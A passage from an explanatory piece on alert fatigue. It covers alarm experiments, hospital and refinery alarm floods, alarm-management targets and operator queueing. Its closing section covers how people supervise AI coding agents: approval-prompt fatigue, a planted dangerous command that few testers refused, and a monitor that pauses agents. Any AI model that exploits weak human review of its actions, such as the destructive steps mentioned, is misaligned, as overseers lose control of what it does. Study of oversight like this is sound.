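Making each check take about 14 seconds had little effect, but adding a third task led people for whom only 10 percent of alarms were real to ignore most of them. Three of the 12 ignored more than 90 percent. So distrust made people ignore alarms they could verify only when they also had a heavy workload. This may be why hospitals, where distrust of alarms and heavy workloads are both common, report so much trouble with alarms.

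These were short experiments with students, who may have been unusually diligent because they knew someone was recording their decisions. A nurse who has checked thousands of false alarms over several years might behave differently.

### What false alerts do to silence

An operator can trust an alerting system in two ways: by acting when an alert sounds (compliance) and by assuming that all is well when none does (reliance). Meyer, who introduced the distinction, suggested that false alerts reduce compliance and missed dangers reduce reliance. If so, a driver whose car issues many needless takeover requests but has never missed a hazard would probably still feel free to read between requests.

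In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. One group had no alert, and another had an alert that was always right. The third group's alert sounded in all 40 trials where the gauge left its safe range, but also in 32 of the other 40. The fourth group's alert never sounded falsely, but it sounded in only eight of the 40 trials where it should have. The two imperfect alerts were right equally often, on 48 of the 80 trials.

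Students with a perfect alert took 0.41 seconds to respond to a failure. Those whose alert often missed failures were just as quick when it sounded (0.37 seconds). Those with many false alerts took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true one, longer than the 0.91 seconds that students with no alert took to spot a failure themselves. Dixon and colleagues think the students with many false alerts were double-checking the gauge.

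The group with many false alerts also did worse at the joystick task than the group with the perfect alert, even while the alert was silent. Neither group's alert ever missed a failure, so participants had no need to watch the gauge during silence. False alerts had reduced both reliance and compliance, whereas missed failures reduced only reliance.

Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations. False alerts are more noticeable than missed failures, so they may give people the general impression that a system is unreliable. The frequent interruptions may also have disrupted the joystick task directly. Or people may have glanced at the gauge during silence so that they could tell whether the next alert was false, not because they suspected a missed failure.

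Other experiments had different results. Manzey and colleagues found no sign that false alarms reduced reliance. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots complied less with traffic alerts as the alerts became more prone to false alarms, but they performed better on a simulated flying task. One possible explanation for the difference is that checking a false alert takes attention away from other work. An operator who still checks every alert may therefore do worse at other tasks than one who has started ignoring them.

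### Is a poor alert worse than none?

In the joystick experiment, students who received many false alerts detected failures less accurately than students with no alert. Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined the results of 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids and estimated that people perform worse with an aid that is right less than about 70 percent of the time than with no aid.

The 70 percent figure is a useful warning, but it can't serve as a target for positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are real. It also counts a detector as right when it stays silent and nothing is wrong. If a danger is present in one check in a thousand, a detector that never sounds is right 99.9 percent of the time. The detector with a d′ of 4.65 in an earlier example was right on 99 percent of checks, yet only 9 percent of its alerts were real.

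A single break-even point, the accuracy above which an alert helps more than it harms, also does not account for the kind of error. Both imperfect alerts in the joystick experiment were right 60 percent of the time, but only the one with many false alerts left people significantly worse at detecting failures than those with no alert. The break-even point should also depend on how well people perform without the alert. An alert that is right 65 percent of the time could help someone who would otherwise be right half the time, but mislead someone who would otherwise be right 90 percent of the time.

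### Too many alerts to deal with

An operator who trusts every alert may still not have time to investigate them all. Suppose a security analyst needs ten minutes to investigate an alert. In an eight-hour shift, the analyst can investigate at most 48. If 200 arrive, at least 152 will go without a proper investigation.

Ancker and colleagues found a pattern like this among the New York clinicians, whose records contained 1.27 million reminders for care such as vaccinations and cancer screening. The clinicians typically accepted about a fifth of the reminders. The acceptance rate was 30 percent lower for each additional reminder per visit.

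Suppose a clinician sees three reminders per visit and accepts 20 percent of them, an average of 0.6 per visit. If adding a fourth reminder lowers the acceptance rate to 14 percent, the average falls to 0.56, so the extra reminder does not increase the number accepted. This is the expected result if clinicians have time for only a fixed number of reminders per visit.

However, the study mostly compared clinicians with one another, and those who received more reminders may have differed in other ways, such as having sicker patients. Ancker and colleagues allowed for some of these differences, but they couldn't judge whether each reminder was useful, so the additional ones may have been less worth accepting.

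The number of patients and visits clinicians had per year made no difference to their acceptance of alerts. Ancker and colleagues conclude that the amount of work does not matter in itself, but annual totals are a poor measure of time pressure. A clinician who works two days a week may see few patients in a year and still be rushed at every appointment.

About a quarter of the reminders were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already seen them for the same patient that year. Acceptance was also 10 percent lower where the share of repeats was five percentage points higher. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder the first time overrode later copies 88 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for those who had accepted it. Many of these clinicians probably overrode the repeats because they had already decided what to do about the patient, not because they were habituated or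 overloaded.

### Alarms in hospital wards

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) is the best-known count of hospital alarms. It covers every bedside monitor alarm over 31 days in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco, with 77 beds in total. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms from 461 patients.

Most of the alarms were silent messages on a screen, but there were still 187 audible ones per bed per day. At that rate, a nurse looking after two patients would hear one about every four minutes. If each took a minute to check, the nurse would spend a quarter of the shift checking alarms.

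Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8 percent were false. Even true alarms often required no action. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93 percent were for episodes too short to need treatment.

These numbers make all three mechanisms plausible, but Drew and colleagues did not measure how nurses responded. They do describe a patient's death, widely reported in 2010, that followed repeated alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing the alarms, and federal investigators blamed alarm fatigue. Failing to remember an alarm fits habituation better than distrust, but it also fits inattentional deafness, which can affect people who have heard very few alarms.

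Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at work in a children's hospital and timed their responses to alarms. Nurses took longer to respond if, in the previous two hours, they had been exposed to more alarms that needed no action. Experienced nurses already know that most alarms are false, so a change over two hours suggests habituation or overload more than a gradual loss of trust. Some of the delay may also be reasonable, because a nurse can learn within two hours that one patient's sensor is loose and stop hurrying to that bed.

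Some alarms stop so soon that people learn to wait before responding. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* covers 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, mostly for blood oxygen levels, and 87 percent of them lasted 30 seconds or less. A nurse who waits half a minute will therefore find that most alarms have stopped by themselves, and each one makes waiting seem more reasonable next time.

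In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, observers judged that intensive care nurses responded effectively to only 38.9 percent of alarms before a training programme. Ineffective responses included responding late, ignoring the alarm, and silencing it or switching it off without finding the cause. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, and positive effects in 14. In some cases, staff deliberately disabled or avoided the alarms because nurses had previously been unable to cope with them.

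### Drivers and security teams

Drivers can often switch a warning off, and many have done so. In 2016, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety inspected cars brought to dealerships for servicing. Systems that warn of or prevent a frontal crash were on in 93 percent of the cars that had them, but systems that respond when a car drifts out of its lane were on in only 51 percent. A later count by the institute found many more of the lane systems on.

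Annoyance is a likely reason for the difference. A lane warning sounds whenever a driver crosses a line without indicating, which drivers often do on purpose. A collision warning is rarer and harder to dismiss as unnecessary. Switching off the lane warning is a fairly clear sign that a driver considers it useless, but it shows nothing about habituation, because a driver who no longer noticed the warning would have no reason to turn it off.

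Security teams can't usually turn their alerts off, so they have to choose which to pursue. In 2013, criminals stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the American retailer Target. The company's security software had raised alerts about the intrusion, but Target later said its team had evaluated the activity and decided it did not need immediate follow-up.

In hindsight this was a serious mistake. Whether it was unreasonable depends on how many similar alerts the team had received and how many of those had been false. The people who had to investigate the alerts also had other work to do, so the case could equally illustrate distrust, overload or an ordinary error of judgement.

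### The controllers who did not ignore false alerts

Air traffic controllers seem likely candidates for the cry-wolf effect because many of their alerts are needless. Their radar software raises a conflict alert when it predicts that two aircraft will come too close. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that in American centres handling aircraft en route, 62 percent of conflict alerts and 91 percent of warnings that an aircraft was too low were nuisances.

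*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) used radar recordings to examine how controllers responded to 497 conflict alerts at five facilities. Of these alerts, 47 percent were false. The facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or late responses, which suggests that false alerts had not taught controllers to ignore true ones. Those facilities also had no more cases of aircraft coming too close.

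The most likely explanation is that the controllers weren't depending on the alerts. Wickens and colleagues found that they often acted before the alert sounded. A controller who has been following two converging aircraft already knows whether an alert about them is justified, much like the participants who could check the containers in the simulated plant. For the driver with the book, however, the request may be the first sign of trouble.

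Controllers may also have found the false alerts easier to forgive because they could see the reason for them. Two aircraft were passing closer than usual, even if they would have stayed safely apart. Too few of the alerts may also have been false to weaken the controllers' responses. Slightly more than half were true, a far higher share than among the heart-rhythm alarms in San Francisco. In an experiment by Getty and colleagues (1995), cited by Manzey and colleagues, people still responded quickly when 39 percent of alarms were real and clearly slowed down only at 25 percent.

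The study provides limited evidence against the cry-wolf effect. It covered only five facilities, a small number for detecting a trend. Also, if controllers respond to conflicts they have found themselves, their performance doesn't show whether they trust the alerts. They might still dismiss an alert about a conflict they had missed.

*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes a more severe case in West African upper airspace, where experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months as false. The two true alerts are too few to measure reliably how controllers there respond to true alerts.

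### Measuring alert fatigue

Researchers seldom measure alert fatigue directly. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers don't agree on how to measure it and lack good evidence on how strongly the number of alarms is related to fatigue. Many studies count alarms and assume that a large number causes fatigue. Others count how often people override alerts, which Ancker and colleagues put at 49 to 96 percent across earlier studies of medical software. But an override may be the right decision. For example, a doctor should dismiss a warning about combining two drugs if they know the patient has taken them together safely for years.

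Counting ignored alerts can overstate how many alerts are nuisances. Friedman-Berg and colleagues based their estimates of nuisance alerts partly on how often controllers responded. If controllers had begun to ignore alerts that mattered, this method could have counted some of those as nuisances and so understated how often controllers ignored important alerts.

Questionnaires measure how people feel about alarms. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* surveyed 70 nurses at a German university hospital in early 2024. Nurses who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more alarm fatigue than those who worked less. This is some evidence against the idea that fatigue grows with exposure, although a survey of 70 nurses could easily have missed a moderate difference.

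A better test would keep the rest of the workload constant and compare how quickly the same people respond to genuine, equally serious alerts after few needless alerts and after many. This is possible in a simulator, but real wards rarely have enough genuine emergencies for such a test.

Asking people about fatigue can also miss those who have stopped paying attention to alerts. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant said that the hospital's record system gave no effective alerts, so staff didn't rely on them and "there’s no fatigue involved there". This person might score low on a fatigue questionnaire even if they would overlook an important alert.

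## Keeping the number of alerts within what people can handle

On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. A thunderstorm had disrupted the plant that morning, and flammable liquid built up behind a closed valve that the control system showed as open. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators in the control room received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

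This was an alert flood, a period when alerts arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. The operator can miss an important alert even if every alert in the flood is correct.

### Twelve hours of alarms at Toledo

A much longer flood of alarms preceded a fire at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, on 20 September 2022, which killed two brothers who worked there. A series of process upsets set off 3,712 alarms at one control-room console between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m., according to *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), a report by the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB).

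A vessel was overfilling with naphtha, a flammable liquid similar to petrol, so at 5:41 pm an operator opened a valve to send the excess to another part of the refinery. There it filled a tower and overflowed into a drum that normally held only gas for the furnaces and boilers. The drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10, but nobody in the control room radioed the workers outside until 6:17. In those seven minutes, the console received 55 alarms. The workers tried to drain the drum, and the naphtha they released caught fire at 6:46. The valve stayed open until 7:04.

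The most frequent alarm in the last 75 minutes was for high flow into the drum. At 6:30 it sounded 22 times in one minute. It could have led the operators to the source of the naphtha, but the CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it.

The CSB concluded that the flood of alarms contributed to the deaths by overwhelming the operators. It was not the only cause, since the same drum had overfilled in much the same way in 2019 and the refinery had not added any equipment to prevent a repeat. The CSB also thinks that shutting the unit down would probably have let the staff catch up. When operators can't work faster, they can sometimes slow or stop the process so that it produces fewer problems.

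### What deserves an alarm

Plants accumulate thousands of alarms because an engineer can add one on a computer in minutes. On old control panels, each alarm needed its own lamp and wiring.

Three documents guide efforts to control the number of alarms. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), usually known as EEMUA 191, is the fourth edition of a guide that an association of plant owners and operators first issued in 1999. ISA-18.2 is the American standard and IEC 62682 the international one. Their basic rule is that an alarm must report something abnormal that needs a timely response from the operator. A message that needs no response belongs in a log or on another screen. In *Why is alarm management an issue?*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive also expects operators to have enough time to complete the response before the situation gets worse.

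Plants apply the rule through rationalisation, in which a team of operators and engineers goes through the alarms one at a time and records the reason for each. For the filling tank in the earlier example, the record might look like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What causes the alarm? | The inlet valve has stuck open |
| What happens if nobody responds? | The tank overflows |
| What should the operator do? | Close the second valve |
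| How long does the operator have? | Ten minutes (12 until the overflow, less two for the valve to close) |
| What priority should it have? | Low if the tank holds water, high if it holds petrol |

A bad answer to any of the first four questions can be enough to reject the alarm. If the operator has nothing to do, the signal isn't an alarm. If the operator has only 30 seconds to respond, the plant needs an automatic shut-off instead. If another alarm already tells the operator to close the same valve for the same reason, one of the two can be removed.

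An alert's priority depends on how bad the consequence is and how soon the operator has to act. In *Alarm Management By the Numbers*, VanCamp recommends considering only the direct consequence. If a team imagines the operator's response failing, then the automatic protection, then the next person's response, it will rate almost everything critical.

Rationalising 5,000 alarms takes more than 4,000 hours of staff time if a team of five spends ten minutes on each. Many plants therefore start with the alarms that sound most often. According to VanCamp, ten sources out of many thousands can produce about 80 percent of the alarms that operators receive.

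### Where the targets come from

*Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre, compiles the usual targets from the standards and guides then in force.

| Measure | Target for one operator's console |
|---|---|
| Average rate in steady operation | About 1 alarm per 10 minutes |
| Highest number in any 10 minutes | 10 |
| Time spent in a flood (more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes) | Less than 1 percent |
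| Mix of priorities | About 80 percent low, 15 percent medium, 5 percent high |

The first row is based on an operator needing about 10 minutes to assess a problem, act on it and see the reading recover before the next alarm. VanCamp, who works for a maker of control systems and sits on the ISA-18.2 committee, says the targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped write the documents. Those documents give 12 alarms an hour, or two per 10 minutes, as the most an operator can manage in the long run.

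Researchers at Louisiana State University later tested alarm rate standards. In *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (Uhack, 2010), 39 people responded to alarms on a pipeline simulator. The participants were students, according to *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, a Chemical Processing article by two people involved in the research. They responded equally fast at one, two, five and ten alarms per 10 minutes, but much more slowly at 20.

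Buddaraju (2011), in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, tested 25 working pipeline and refinery operators for an hour at a time, at rates of 15 to 30 alarms per 10 minutes. They responded significantly more slowly when the rate rose from 25 to 30. They spent an average of 19 seconds on each alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 seconds at the highest. At the highest rate, a new alarm arrives every 20 seconds, so an operator who needs 26 seconds for each would still have about 42 of the 180 alarms waiting after an hour.

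The targets therefore look cautious, as Chemical Processing points out, but the experiments are better evidence of an upper limit than of a comfortable workload. The operators in them only had to respond to alarms. A real operator also has to run the plant and talk to people, and may need ten minutes, rather than 26 seconds, to find out why a tank is filling. Toledo was far beyond the upper limit. At 26 seconds each, the 281 alarms in its busiest ten minutes would have taken one operator two hours.

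Factors other than the rate also matter. In 1998, explosions at an Australian gas plant killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing for the oil and gas industry, reports that the operators there received 300 to 400 alarms a day and routinely ignored them. That is two to three alarms every 10 minutes, or two to three times the target and somewhat more than the long-run maximum. But Uhack's students responded just as fast at ten alarms every 10 minutes as at one, so the operators may have ignored the alarms more because few needed a response than because there were so many.

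A monthly average can also hide a flood. One percent of a 30-day month is 7.2 hours, so a plant could have a seven-hour flood on a single shift and still meet the target. The Toledo console met the ISA targets in most months of 2022. It averaged 9.5 alarms an hour on the day before the fire and 254.5 an hour on the day of the fire.

The CSB therefore asked ISA to add targets for individual floods, such as targets for their duration and peak. EEMUA 191, which already has some, describes 20 to 100 alarms in the 10 minutes after an upset as hard to cope with, and warns that above 100 the operator will very probably stop using the alarm system. According to the CSB, the refinery now reviews its floods daily as well as monthly and investigates every 10-minute period in which a console exceeds a set number of alarms.

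### Ways to cut the number, and what they can hide

The simplest techniques deal with a reading that hovers around its limit and sets off the same alarm repeatedly. With a dead band, the alarm clears only after the reading has moved well back inside the limit. A tank alarm might sound at 76 percent and clear at 72 percent, so small fluctuations don't restart it. With a delay, the reading has to stay beyond the limit for some seconds before the alarm sounds.

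The CSB concluded that these two techniques would have made the alarm flood at Toledo more manageable, and that the operators could then have stopped the naphtha. The second claim is harder to accept than the first. In the last 75 minutes, the console received 765 alarms from 203 sources, and six alarms accounted for 47 percent of the total. Removing those six would have left about 54 alarms per 10 minutes. Even if each of the 203 sources had sounded only once, the operators would have received 27 per 10 minutes, about the rate at which the operators in Buddaraju's study began to fall behind.

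Dead bands and delays can both hide a real event. If the tank's level drops to 73 percent and then starts rising fast, the alarm makes no new sound, because it never cleared. A delay uses up part of the time budget. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* describes an intensive care unit that lowered its limit for blood oxygen from 90 to 88 percent and lengthened the delay before the alarm sounded from 10 to 15 seconds. The extra five seconds seems acceptable there, since many such alarms stop by themselves, but it would use up most of the time the driver with the book has to start braking.

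Grouping combines alarms that have the same cause. When a pump stops, it can set off separate alarms for the pump, low flow and low pressure, although the operator needs to know only that the pump has stopped. On Air France 447, a message that grouped the failures under "airspeed unreliable" might have helped the crew more than a list of consequences did. However, the software has to identify the cause correctly. If a pipe bursts just after the pump stops, the low pressure looks like part of a fault the operator already knows about.

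Suppression by plant state turns off alarms that make no sense in the current conditions, such as a low-flow alarm while a pump is off for maintenance. But the software may misjudge the conditions, or its designers may have overlooked a case in which the alarm still mattered. Rules of this kind silenced Air France 447's stall warning and kept TCAS from giving the jet near Washington an instruction.

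Operators can also suppress alarms themselves, which is called shelving. A shelved alarm disappears from the list and normally comes back after a set time. At Toledo, an operator shelved both high-level alarms on the tower as it was filling with naphtha. This was an understandable way to quieten the console, but the tower later overflowed into the drum. The refinery allowed operators to shelve some alarms for up to 12 hours. A shorter limit would help, and so would bringing a shelved alarm back if the reading keeps getting worse. Some systems don't let operators shelve safety alarms at all.

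Ranking keeps all the alarms but shows the most important ones first. In Uhack's experiment, people responded faster when the display grouped alarms by priority instead of listing them by time. Buddaraju found no significant difference for working operators, although 80 percent of them preferred the grouped display. In both experiments, people kept up with the important alarms by spending less time on the others. Ranking is meant to have this effect, but a low-priority alarm with a serious cause may wait a long time as a result. Ranking can also fail when there are too many alarms of every kind. The alarm on the Toledo drum was colour-coded as high priority, but the operators still took seven minutes to respond.

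### Whether operators do better

These techniques reliably reduce the number of alarms, but it is less certain that they help operators deal with emergencies. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* (Stanton, Harrison and colleagues) reviewed the published evidence and found that reducing alarms had worked less well than expected, apparently because it deprived operators of information.

*Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations* (Simonson, Keebler and colleagues, 2022) reports a more recent experiment, in which 11 operators at a Canadian ethylene plant dealt with the failure of a large compressor in a realistic simulator. While isolating the plant, they had to find a valve that had stayed open although the display showed it as closed. In some runs they received about 250 alarms. In others, software that took the plant's state into account cut these to about five. The team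 separately varied whether an automatic routine did most of the isolation. This routine reduced the operator's control actions from about 120 to eight.

Operators reported a lower workload with five alarms than with 250. But Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?*, co-written by several members of the team, reports that the plant burned off about the same amount of gas either way. The researchers measured the gas burned from the first alarm until the operator found the faulty valve, so having fewer alarms apparently didn't help operators find it much sooner. The automatic routine reduced both the workload and the gas burned. Simonson and colleagues report that alarm design affected workload and performance when they analysed the two together, but in their main findings they credit the state-based alarms only with a lower workload.

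Eleven operators are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. They also knew that a valve would fail, so they may have searched for it however many alarms there were. In a real upset, they would not have been told to look, and having fewer alarms might matter more. Still, the experiment is a reason not to treat a lower alarm count as proof of safer operation.

Hospitals have had similar results. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient to Improve* describes an intensive care unit that changed the standard settings on its heart monitors and trained its nurses in alarm management. The targeted alarms fell by 24 percent overall, although alarms for extra heartbeats rose from 3,233 to 5,330 because the unit had tightened that limit. The nurses' attitudes to alarms, reported alarm fatigue and alarm practices did not improve. They might hardly have noticed a 24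 percent cut, which would turn an alarm every four minutes into one about every five.

A larger reduction is possible if staff stop monitoring patients who don't need it. *Indication‐specific event rates among hospitalized patients undergoing continuous cardiac monitoring* cites a study of low-risk patients admitted with chest pain. Heart monitoring changed the treatment of 0.2 percent of them and produced an average of 4.7 alarms an hour. If each patient wore a monitor for one day, that would be about 56,000 alarms for every patient whose treatment changed. Al Janabi, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *A Multimodal Quality Improvement Initiative to Reduce Non-ICU Telemetry Overutilization*, describe how their hospital made orders for heart monitoring expire at noon on the second day unless a doctor decided to continue.

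Stopping unnecessary monitoring has an advantage over delaying or suppressing alarms, because a doctor decides in advance for each patient. But it also removes the alarm for the one patient in 500 who needs it. Researchers can't tell a safe reduction from a dangerous one by counting alarms alone, since unplugging every monitor would also eliminate alarms. They also have to count the real events staff missed and measure how quickly staff responded to the rest.

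### Practice alerts

When a system works well, operators may rarely see a genuine emergency. Adding test events can help. For example, airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and shows screeners afterwards whether they spotted them. This gives people practice and makes what they are looking for less rare.

The detector described earlier produced 1,098 alerts, of which 99 were real. Adding 300 test alerts would raise the share that require a response from 9 percent to 29 percent. Real emergencies are too rare to measure how well operators respond, but the tests would make this possible. If operators respond correctly to all 300, their true failure rate is probably below 1 percent, provided they treat tests and real alerts alike.

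However, the operator now has 300 more alerts to deal with, and only 7 percent of all alerts report a real danger. An operator who learns this may assume that a convincing alert is a test. The tests therefore have to look exactly like real alerts, and the system has to withdraw a test immediately if a real alert arrives. Operators also need to be held accountable for missing a test, since otherwise ignoring alerts has no consequences for them.

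In a car, a test could be an occasional takeover request on an empty stretch of road. In experiments, drivers took over about a second faster the second time, so practice may well help. But a driver who finds nothing wrong may learn to distrust the requests. Telling the driver afterwards that the request was for practice, and making practice requests only every few weeks, could reduce this problem.

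Test alerts are unsuitable for a plant in the middle of an upset, because a false one could lead to a dangerous action. Simulator training is safer, and it is the kind of expensive training that Bainbridge thought the most successful automation would need. The CSB notes that Toledo had no simulator for the unit where the upset began, so its operators learned to handle upsets during real ones.

### One operator, many machines

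When an operator supervises several machines, one may need help while the operator is busy with another. Alerts then form a queue, and its length depends heavily on how busy the operator is.

If alerts arrive at random and handling one takes *s* minutes on average, the mean time an alert waits before the operator starts on it is

*s* × *u* / (1 − *u*)

where *u* is the share of the time that the operator spends handling alerts. This standard result assumes that handling times vary widely, with many short ones and a few long ones. With an average of four minutes, it gives these waiting times:

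| Alerts per hour | Share of time busy | Mean wait | Alerts that wait more than 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 2 minutes | 6% |
| 10 | 67% | 8 minutes | 29% |
| 13 | 87% | 26 minutes | 62% |

Going from 10 alerts an hour to 13 adds 30 percent to the work but more than triples the wait. At 13 an hour, the operator is busy 87 percent of the time and has few gaps in which to catch up after several alerts arrive together. At 10 an hour, the operator is idle for a third of the shift. That idle time keeps the queue short, so using it to supervise more machines would lengthen the wait. If every alert took exactly four minutes, the waits would be half as long but would grow by the same proportion.

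Whether an alarm rate is manageable depends on how long each alarm takes to handle. The long-run maximum for process plants is 12 alarms an hour. At that rate, the formula gives a mean wait of under three seconds if each alarm takes 26 seconds to handle, as in the simulator. If each takes four minutes, the mean wait is 16 minutes, and nearly half of the alarms wait longer than the ten minutes that the operator of the tank has.

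Handling urgent alerts first helps, as long as few alerts are urgent. At 10 alerts an hour, if 5 percent are urgent, their mean wait falls from 8 minutes to 2.8, and the others wait 8.3. If half are urgent, they wait 4 minutes and the others 12. This is a good reason for plants to give high priority to only about one alarm in twenty.

### Remote help for driverless cars

Companies that run driverless taxis have staff in remote centres who help when a car can't decide what to do. The car typically sends its camera pictures with a question, such as whether it may drive around a parked lorry, and a person answers.

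The company can shorten waits by letting all of its operators share one queue. If requests take four minutes on average, a car waits an average of 8 minutes for a single operator who gets 10 requests an hour. The average wait falls to 3.2 minutes when two operators share 20 requests an hour, and to 13 seconds when ten share 100. The operators are equally busy in all three cases, but in a larger group somebody is more likely to be free.

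The handling time has to include the time it takes to understand the scene, because an operator who has just been helping one car doesn't yet know what is happening around the next. Handling time may also depend on the type of vehicle. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 people watched for hazards around a simulated car or drone. They rated the drone as more work and felt less aware of its surroundings, probably because hazards could also come from above and below. These are self-ratings, not measurements of what they noticed, but they suggest that a staffing level that works for cars may not work for drones.

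We can't judge staffing from the number of cars per operator alone. If each car requests help once every four hours, ten operators who together handle 100 requests an hour can support 400 cars. If better software halves the number of requests per car, the same ten operators can support 800 cars with the same short wait for help.

All of these figures assume that the cars need help independently of one another. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out many of San Francisco's traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, said its cars can handle dark traffic lights but sometimes ask a person to confirm. It said a spike in these requests had created a backlog. Some cars waited at junctions for an answer and added to the traffic jams.

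The better software would make such a flood of requests worse. The company would still have only ten operators, because it doesn't need more on an ordinary day, and together they can answer 150 requests an hour. If all 400 cars ask for help once within the same hour, about 250 will still be waiting at the end of it, and the last will wait about an hour and 40 minutes. With 800 cars, about 650 will be waiting, and the last will wait more than four hours.

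A remote operator is therefore a poor safeguard against anything urgent. The car has to reach a safe state by itself, preferably outside a junction. For less urgent requests, the company can apply the idea of grouping by cause. If 400 cars send requests about traffic lights that are out, one operator could answer all of them, but a wrong answer would send every car into its junction at once.

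## Alerts and approval prompts from AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, carries out a task by choosing and taking many steps itself. A coding agent fixing a bug reads files, edits them, runs commands and checks the results, sometimes for hours. Nearly all of these steps are harmless, but the agent could also delete a database or publish a password. Meanwhile, its operator, like the driver with the book, has often turned to something else.

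Agents contact people in three ways. In an approval prompt, the agent asks for permission to take one action, such as deleting a folder, and waits for the answer. In a notice, the agent tells the operator about something but keeps working. A page summons on-call staff, usually because a separate monitoring program has flagged what the agent is doing.

An approval prompt has no deadline, because the action can't do any harm until somebody allows it. An operator who responds an hour late loses only an hour of the agent's work. With notices and pages, the operator has limited time to respond, because the agent may take dozens more steps before anybody reads the message. All three use up the operator's attention.

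A monitor can remove the time pressure by stopping the agent before alerting the user. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one that pauses a long-running agent and alerts the user, who can let it continue if the alarm was false. The monitor checks the whole sequence of actions because each can seem acceptable on its own while together they have a result the user would never have approved. Someone who approves actions one at a time could miss this even if they paid full attention.

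### Two hundred prompts a day

Suppose an agent asks for permission 200 times in an eight-hour day, and a proper check takes 30 seconds. The checks take 100 minutes, about a fifth of the day, and a prompt arrives every 2.4 minutes on average, so the operator can't concentrate on much else. Glancing at each prompt for three seconds would take only ten minutes. This saves the operator an hour and a half every day, and can cause harm only on the rare day when a command is dangerous.

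Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts, and warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the acceptance rate at 97 percent.

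If 97 of 100 commands are harmless, a careful reviewer will approve 97, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they can evidently say no. But people often reject a plan because they want the work done differently, which takes less vigilance than spotting one bad command among hundreds. The number of users who have arranged not to be asked is more telling. About 62 percent have switched the permission checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

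Anthropic also tested people's attention directly by planting a danger, much as airport software inserts pictures of weapons. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command that did nothing if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

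Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, since even fresh testers let through five in six dangerous commands. The testers had no code of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test could do real damage. The decline looks like fatigue, but part of it may reflect who was answering, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it was promoting an automatic replacement for these prompts. Engineers guarding their own systems would probably do better than 13.6 percent, though nobody has shown how much better.

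*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) combines interviews and a survey of software practitioners. In the survey, 25.2 percent of respondents said that their attention to what agents were doing was limited or had declined. One interviewee paid less attention as the permission requests became familiar, while another had become more cautious after reading horror stories about agents. These findings are self-reported, and people who have stopped reading prompts may not realise it.

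Users also seem to change how they supervise as they gain experience. The Decoder reports Anthropic's finding that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions. Blockchain News reports that this share exceeds 40 percent by about 750 sessions, and that interruptions rise from about 5 percent of turns to 9 percent. Perhaps experienced users have learned to watch the agent and step in when it goes wrong. That avoids needless prompts, but it requires the constant watching that alerts were supposed to end. These users may also be setting harder tasks, which would need more interruptions however closely they watched.

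All of this evidence is fairly thin. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks, and it studies developers at work to help fill the gap.

### Attention as a budget

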